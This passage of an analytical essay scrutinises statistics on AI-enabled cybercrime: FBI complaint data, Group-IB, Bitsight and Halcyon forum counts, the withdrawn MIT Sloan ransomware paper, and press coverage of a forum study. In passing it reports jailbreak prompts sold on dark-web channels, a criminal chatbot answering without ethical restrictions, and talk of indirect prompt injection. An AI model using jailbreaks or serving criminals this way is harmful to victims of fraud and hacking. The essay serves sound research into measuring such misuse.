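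Neither OpenAI nor the FBI can show how much more money scammers made by using AI. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI estimates that the network may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total. The network might have stolen just as much with human translators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Its victims would be unlikely to complain to the FBI, so OpenAI's cases and the FBI's figures may hardly overlap.

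Losses reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses that victims linked to it, that would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI use that victims didn't notice could explain more of the increase, but so could many other factors.

Police could improve these estimates by using computers seized from scam networks. They could match the networks' victims to FBI complaints and check how often victims mentioned AI, both when the scammers had used it and when the scammers had not. That would replace the guesses for *r* and *f* with measurements. Police could also compare a network's takings before and after it started using a chatbot. Growing networks may be more likely to adopt AI, so police would also need data from similar networks that did not use it.

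### What each source can establish

No source here reaches the fifth rung, increased harm, without a comparison of this kind.

| Source | Can establish | Cannot establish | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | What members openly discuss, offer and complain about | What silent groups do, or whether a claimed crime happened | Sell or buy |
| Banned accounts | What particular users asked one company's models to do | How common misuse is, or what users did with other models | Use in crime |
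| Exposed prompt logs | How some attackers worked with AI, including their failures | What careful attackers do, or how typical the cases are | Use in crime |
| Malware samples | That a program calls a model and what it asks for | How many victims it had, unless other records show this | Try; use in crime if found on a victim's device |
| Decoy servers | What kinds of automated attack reach an exposed computer | Who sent them, and often whether AI was involved | Try |
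| Police interviews | How a suspect says they used AI | Whether the account is true or typical, without other evidence | Use in crime, if a seized device confirms it |
| FBI complaints | How many people mentioned AI and how much they say they lost | How often criminals used AI without the victim noticing | Use in crime, if the victim could recognise AI |

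## Checking published claims about AI-enabled crime

The weaknesses that spoil a forum study can also spoil the figures that companies, universities and journalists publish about AI and crime. Eight questions, in this order, catch most of them:

1. Population: which offenders is the claim about?
2. Frame: which forums, channels or incidents could have got into the count?
3. Denominator: out of how many posts, people or attacks?
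4. Classifier error: how many of the counted items don't belong, and how many did the search miss?
5. Honesty: does the claim depend on a seller or forum member telling the truth?
6. Rung: does the evidence show talk, trial, sale, use in crime or increased harm?
7. Outside check: does a source with different weaknesses agree?
8. Interest: who benefits if people believe the claim?

Financial interest comes last because it isn't a reason to dismiss a claim. A company that sells protection against AI-enabled crime may still be right about it, but its interest is a reason to check the other seven points carefully.

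### Group-IB's count of AI threads

The security company Group-IB announced that AI abuse "dominated dark web discussions" in 2025, with 23,621 first posts and 298,231 replies. The numbers come from a white paper, Group-IB's *Weaponized AI*, which gives a count for each year:

| Year | First posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,017 | 24,872 |
| 2020 | 6,021 | 29,190 |
| 2021 | 3,757 | 23,390 |
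| 2022 | 4,592 | 43,516 |
| 2023 | 24,084 | 315,650 |
| 2024 | 26,134 | 279,105 |
| 2025 | 23,621 | 298,231 |

Group-IB's press release correctly gives the growth in first posts since 2019 as 371%, but it overstates the growth in replies as 1,199%. Replies in 2025 were 1,199% of the 2019 number, so they grew by 1,099%.

The choice of 2019 as the starting point matters more than this slip. Almost all of the growth came in 2023, when first posts rose about fivefold. In 2025 there were 2% fewer first posts and 6% fewer replies than in 2023. Group-IB could have used the same data to announce that interest in AI had levelled off.

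Checking whether AI "dominated" forum discussion requires the total number of posts, but Group-IB gives neither that total nor a list of the forums it monitored. Its counts of first posts and replies about AI in 2025 add up to about 322,000. AI could account for at least half of the discussion only if all the monitored forums together had no more than about 644,000 posts that year. Nulled.io alone had roughly 2.5 million a year in 2015 and 2016. Forums have become quieter since then, but AI is still very unlikely to have dominated the discussion.

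"AI abuse" is also too strong a label for these threads. Group-IB searched thread titles for terms related to AI, language models and GPT, so a thread about AI taking programmers' jobs would count. The company doesn't publish its full list of terms or an error rate. It found about 4,800 matching threads a year from 2019 to 2022, almost all before ChatGPT. If those were all false matches and there were as many in 2025, they would make up about a fifth of that year's threads. Some of the early threads were probably about deepfakes or machine learning, so the real share of such errors may be lower.

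The white paper also gives a narrower count, which is much smaller. Group-IB found 108 posts on the dark web and Telegram that contained or sold jailbreak prompts in 2024, and 106 in the first nine months of 2025. It expected strong growth for the full year, but the quarterly totals for 2025 fell from 43 to 40 to 23. If the fourth quarter had matched the third, the year's total would have been only about a fifth above 2024's.

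Group-IB's white paper puts the customer base of three dark AI sellers at "likely" more than 1,000 users, but its press release leaves out "likely". Group-IB does not explain how it arrived at the number.

Its best evidence is a test in which investigators confirmed that a chatbot called Nytheon AI was on sale through Telegram and answered without ethical restrictions. The test reaches the third rung (sell or buy) for one product, and is more informative about criminal AI than the count of 322,000 posts.

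### Bitsight's 67% rise

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. It reports a 67% rise in combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to other software).

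Pogorelec's account does not give the number of mentions or say which parts of the period Bitsight compared. A rise from 30 to 50 mentions is 67%, and so is a rise from 3,000 to 5,000. Allowing for random variation alone, the underlying increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 160% with the smaller counts, and from 59% to 74% with the larger ones.

Bitsight also checked ordinary crime vocabulary on the same forums, a useful comparison that many vendors leave out. AI discussion overall had grown 45%, while mentions of phishing fell 8.5% and mentions of ransomware fell 49%, so the growth in AI discussion was not simply due to busier forums. But the size of the shift depends on the baseline. AI discussion grew 58% relative to mentions of phishing and nearly tripled relative to mentions of ransomware, which probably fell partly because of police action and moves to closed channels. The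 total number of posts would be a better baseline than either.

False matches are a problem here too. Bitsight acknowledges in *AI Man-in-the-Middle* that AI-related searches are noisy and that one of its own returned some clearly irrelevant results. Checking a sample by hand would show how much false matches affect the 67% figure.

Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell 8.7% over the same months, but the chatbots could still have had many customers. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. Some of them may never have paid, but anyone who could lawfully analyse those records would learn far more about sales from them than from counting mentions.

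The seller of MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool, claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight said it could not verify this, but argued that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That is true only if the accurate findings are flaws that a buyer could exploit.

### Halcyon's surge in AI tools

Halcyon's figures come from a conference talk in June 2026 by Cynthia Kaiser, who runs its ransomware research. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Kaiser's team looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five markets. Posts mentioning AI tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,800%.

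The December number looks too low. It amounts to about one post for every three sources for the month, even though sellers had been advertising dark AI since 2023. Group-IB's search, though different, found about 2,000 new AI threads a month in 2025. Halcyon may have started monitoring some channels only in January or February, which alone would create a surge. A list of the sources it covered each month would show whether this happened.

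There was probably some real increase. Hughes, Collier and Thomas also saw more requests and adverts for AI services from January 2026, in forum data they collected separately. Their observation is evidence of a rise, but not of a 39-fold one.

Kaiser's own description of the market suggests that counting posts may also overstate the number of sellers. Sellers run a website, a Telegram bot, a Telegram channel and a forum thread at the same time, so customers can still find them if one closes. If each seller posted once a week in all four places for four weeks, 1,486 posts would represent only about 93 sellers.

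It is also unclear what the team counted. Muncaster describes posts "mentioning the technology", while CSO Online (2026) calls them "AI utility posts", which sounds more like adverts. CSO Online also reports that some sellers using the WormGPT name take buyers' money and deliver nothing, so even a correct count of adverts would overstate the number of working products.

Halcyon sells anti-ransomware services, as Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) notes. That gives the company a reason to present an alarming number, but the missing list of sources would be a problem no matter who did the count.

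### What vendors can see that academics cannot

Vendors' totals differ so much that they cannot be measuring the same thing. Flashpoint (2026) reports more than 22 million "illicit AI discussions". Flashpoint's earlier guide, *AI and Threat Intelligence*, reports 2.6 million AI-related posts over five months, about eight times Group-IB's total for all of 2025. Flashpoint says it tracks more than 100,000 sources, so a larger total is to be expected. Without the total number of posts from those sources, nobody can tell whether AI makes up a larger share of the discussion there.

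Security companies have access that most academics lack. Bitsight's *State of the Underground* (2026) describes monitoring of invite-only areas and more than 50 million records a month, and Flashpoint says its analysts are embedded in closed criminal forums. Outsiders can't easily verify these claims, but access to closed forums can matter. The seller of MONST3R-AI advertised on a restricted forum, so a study of open forums like the one by Hughes, Collier and Thomas would have missed the advertisement.

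Vendors' access to criminal forums is a good reason to take their individual discoveries seriously, but it does not make their percentages more reliable. To help readers check those percentages, a company could publish the number of forums it covered, the monthly total of all posts and the results of a hand-checked sample without naming a forum or exposing an undercover account.

Vendors can at least state the limits of their data, as NordLayer does. It explains that its counts measure discussion rather than crimes or victims, and cover only the sources it monitors.

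Vendors should also apply the same standard to rises and falls. Bitsight introduces its 2026 report by warning that "a lower number is not a safer number". This is reasonable, since criminals may have moved somewhere less visible. But a rise doesn't necessarily mean more danger either, because the company may have started monitoring more forums or members may have repeated their adverts.

### The MIT paper on AI and ransomware

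Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025) that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The team labelled eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, without examining the individual attacks for signs of AI. If the groups had used AI in only 5% of their attacks, the correct figure would have been about 4%, but this method would still have produced 80.83%.

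The paper's footnotes show how little evidence there was for the labels:

| Group | Attacks | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV, BlackBasta | 1,707 | Advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Akira | 314 | A web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | A security company's article on how it detected the group |
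| DragonForce | 84 | A page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | A Check Point Research report on the group's alleged use of AI |

*Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. Without the four groups those advisories cover, the share of attacks attributed to AI falls from 80.83% to 20%. The Akira page was a prediction about the following year. FunkSec is the only group whose cited source alleges existing AI use in its title. The group accounts for 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total, and even that source could not show that AI played a part in all of them.

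The denominator was also wrong. Siegel and colleagues call 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in a later table of their paper add up to exactly 2,811. So the 80.83% seems to be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, with every other ransomware group left out. The table also describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

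An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The figure spread before anyone corrected it. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, objected that the paper claimed without evidence that almost all the major ones used AI. He also pointed out that it discussed Emotet, malware he said had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

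Techzine also mentions that Google's AI Overview found no evidence for the percentage. This adds very little, because an AI summary of web pages is not an independent check on ransomware attacks.

Beaumont was right to criticize the paper, but he went further and wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that companies investigating break-ins still find familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. These findings are good evidence of how attackers get in but weaker evidence of what they do next, since a group that enters with a stolen password could still use a chatbot to sort the victim's files or negotiate the ransom.

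SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* takes a position between the two. SentinelLABS thinks language models are speeding up ransomware work, including phishing, sorting stolen data and negotiation, without transforming it. It also belongs to a security vendor, but its conclusion is less alarming than its commercial interest would suggest. The paper does not estimate the share of attacks that involve AI, which would require a random sample of attacks and evidence from each one.

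### Press coverage of the 2026 forum study

Reassuring claims can fail the same tests. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press release about the study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, describes an analysis of "a dataset of 100 million posts". The University of Strathclyde, LBC's *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their work, research suggests* and Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) report the same figure. Because all four repeat one claim, they don't count as separate confirmations of it.

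The figure of more than 100 million posts is roughly the size of the CrimeBB archive, from which people read 3,203 threads. It would have been accurate to say that the study searched an archive of that size. Saying that it "analysed" the posts suggests that it was very unlikely to have missed anything.

Some coverage also broadened the findings. Desmarais (2026), in *Cybercriminals gave AI a go — and came away disappointed, study finds*, quotes the researchers as finding that "[AI] tools" were not particularly useful, but the original wording is "these tools", meaning dark AI products. Desmarais also applies "no significant evidence" to hackers' use of AI in general, whereas the researchers used it about dark AI helping people to learn or beginners to build working tools. The same study found that ordinary chatbots saved time for people who could already program.

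Gilmour (2026), in *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI, study finds*, reports that the study found most hackers lack the skills or resources for real innovation. Edinburgh's press release says the same of cybercriminals. The study did not measure this. Its argument that the cybercrime underground has little capacity for new technology comes mainly from earlier research, which the team summarises before presenting its own data. Strathclyde more cautiously referred to "many" cybercrime actors rather than "most".

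Both universities' press releases also report the researchers' warning that the most pressing risks probably come from companies adopting poorly secured AI agents. This may well be true, but it is the researchers' judgement about the wider world, and the forum data do not support it. The team found no discussion of criminals exploiting companies' AI systems in practice, apart from some minor talk about badly built websites. If a lack of discussion on the forums is evidence that AI has not transformed hacking, it should also be at least weak evidence that this risk is not yet urgent.

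The study also covered only open forums, while "cybercriminals" in a headline includes invitation-only groups and fraud gangs that never post. News stories can include this kind of limit. In *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, a story about Sophos's forum research, Palmer (2026) notes that the loudest supporters and opponents of AI led the discussion, while others may have been testing it quietly.

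The headlines, from May 2026, also predate the update in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas report "mass adoption" of Claude for coding. The team read 575 threads for the update, but a language model had picked 548 of them because they seemed to be about AI coding, so the sample can show what adopters do but not how common they are. The rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude is better evidence that adoption grew, although people can mention a product without using it.

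Universities benefit from press coverage, and researchers can have their own leanings. Hughes, Collier and Thomas describe their paper as critical and object to much of the hype around AI. Their conclusion that AI companies' safeguards slow beginners down is somewhat more credible because it favours companies they criticise elsewhere.

### Claims the evidence can support

| Published claim | Strongest version the evidence supports | Highest rung |
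|---|---|---|
| AI abuse dominated dark web discussions in 2025 | On forums that Group-IB monitors, threads with AI terms in their titles rose about fivefold in 2023 and were about as numerous in 2025 | Talk |
| Talk of AI agents rose 67% | On 16 forums, members mentioned AI agents and related subjects more often during seven months of 2026, while talk of phishing fell slightly | Talk |
| AI crime tools surged by more than 3,800% | Sellers widely advertised AI tools and stolen AI accounts in February 2026, probably more than in December | Sell or buy |
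| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Some ransomware groups use AI for parts of their work, in an unknown share of attacks | Use in crime |
| AI has failed to make inroads with cybercriminals | On open forums up to December 2025, researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners to hack or transformed hacking businesses, though members used it for spam, scams and routine coding | Sell or buy |
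| Companies' insecure AI agents are the most pressing risk | The researchers consider this the greater risk, for reasons that do not come from their forum data | None |
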